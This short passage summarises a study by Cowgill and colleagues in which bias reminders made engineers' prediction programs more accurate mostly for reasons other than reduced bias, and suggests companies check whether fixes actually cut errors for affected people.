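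In Cowgill and colleagues' study, engineers who received a reminder about bias wrote more accurate programs, but most of the improvement came from something other than reduced bias. Without a comparison of the programs' predictions with real scores, the engineers could reasonably have concluded that the reminder had made their programs less biased. Companies could check their own teams in a similar way by recording which problems each person raises before a system's release, then testing whether fixing them reduced errors for the people affected.
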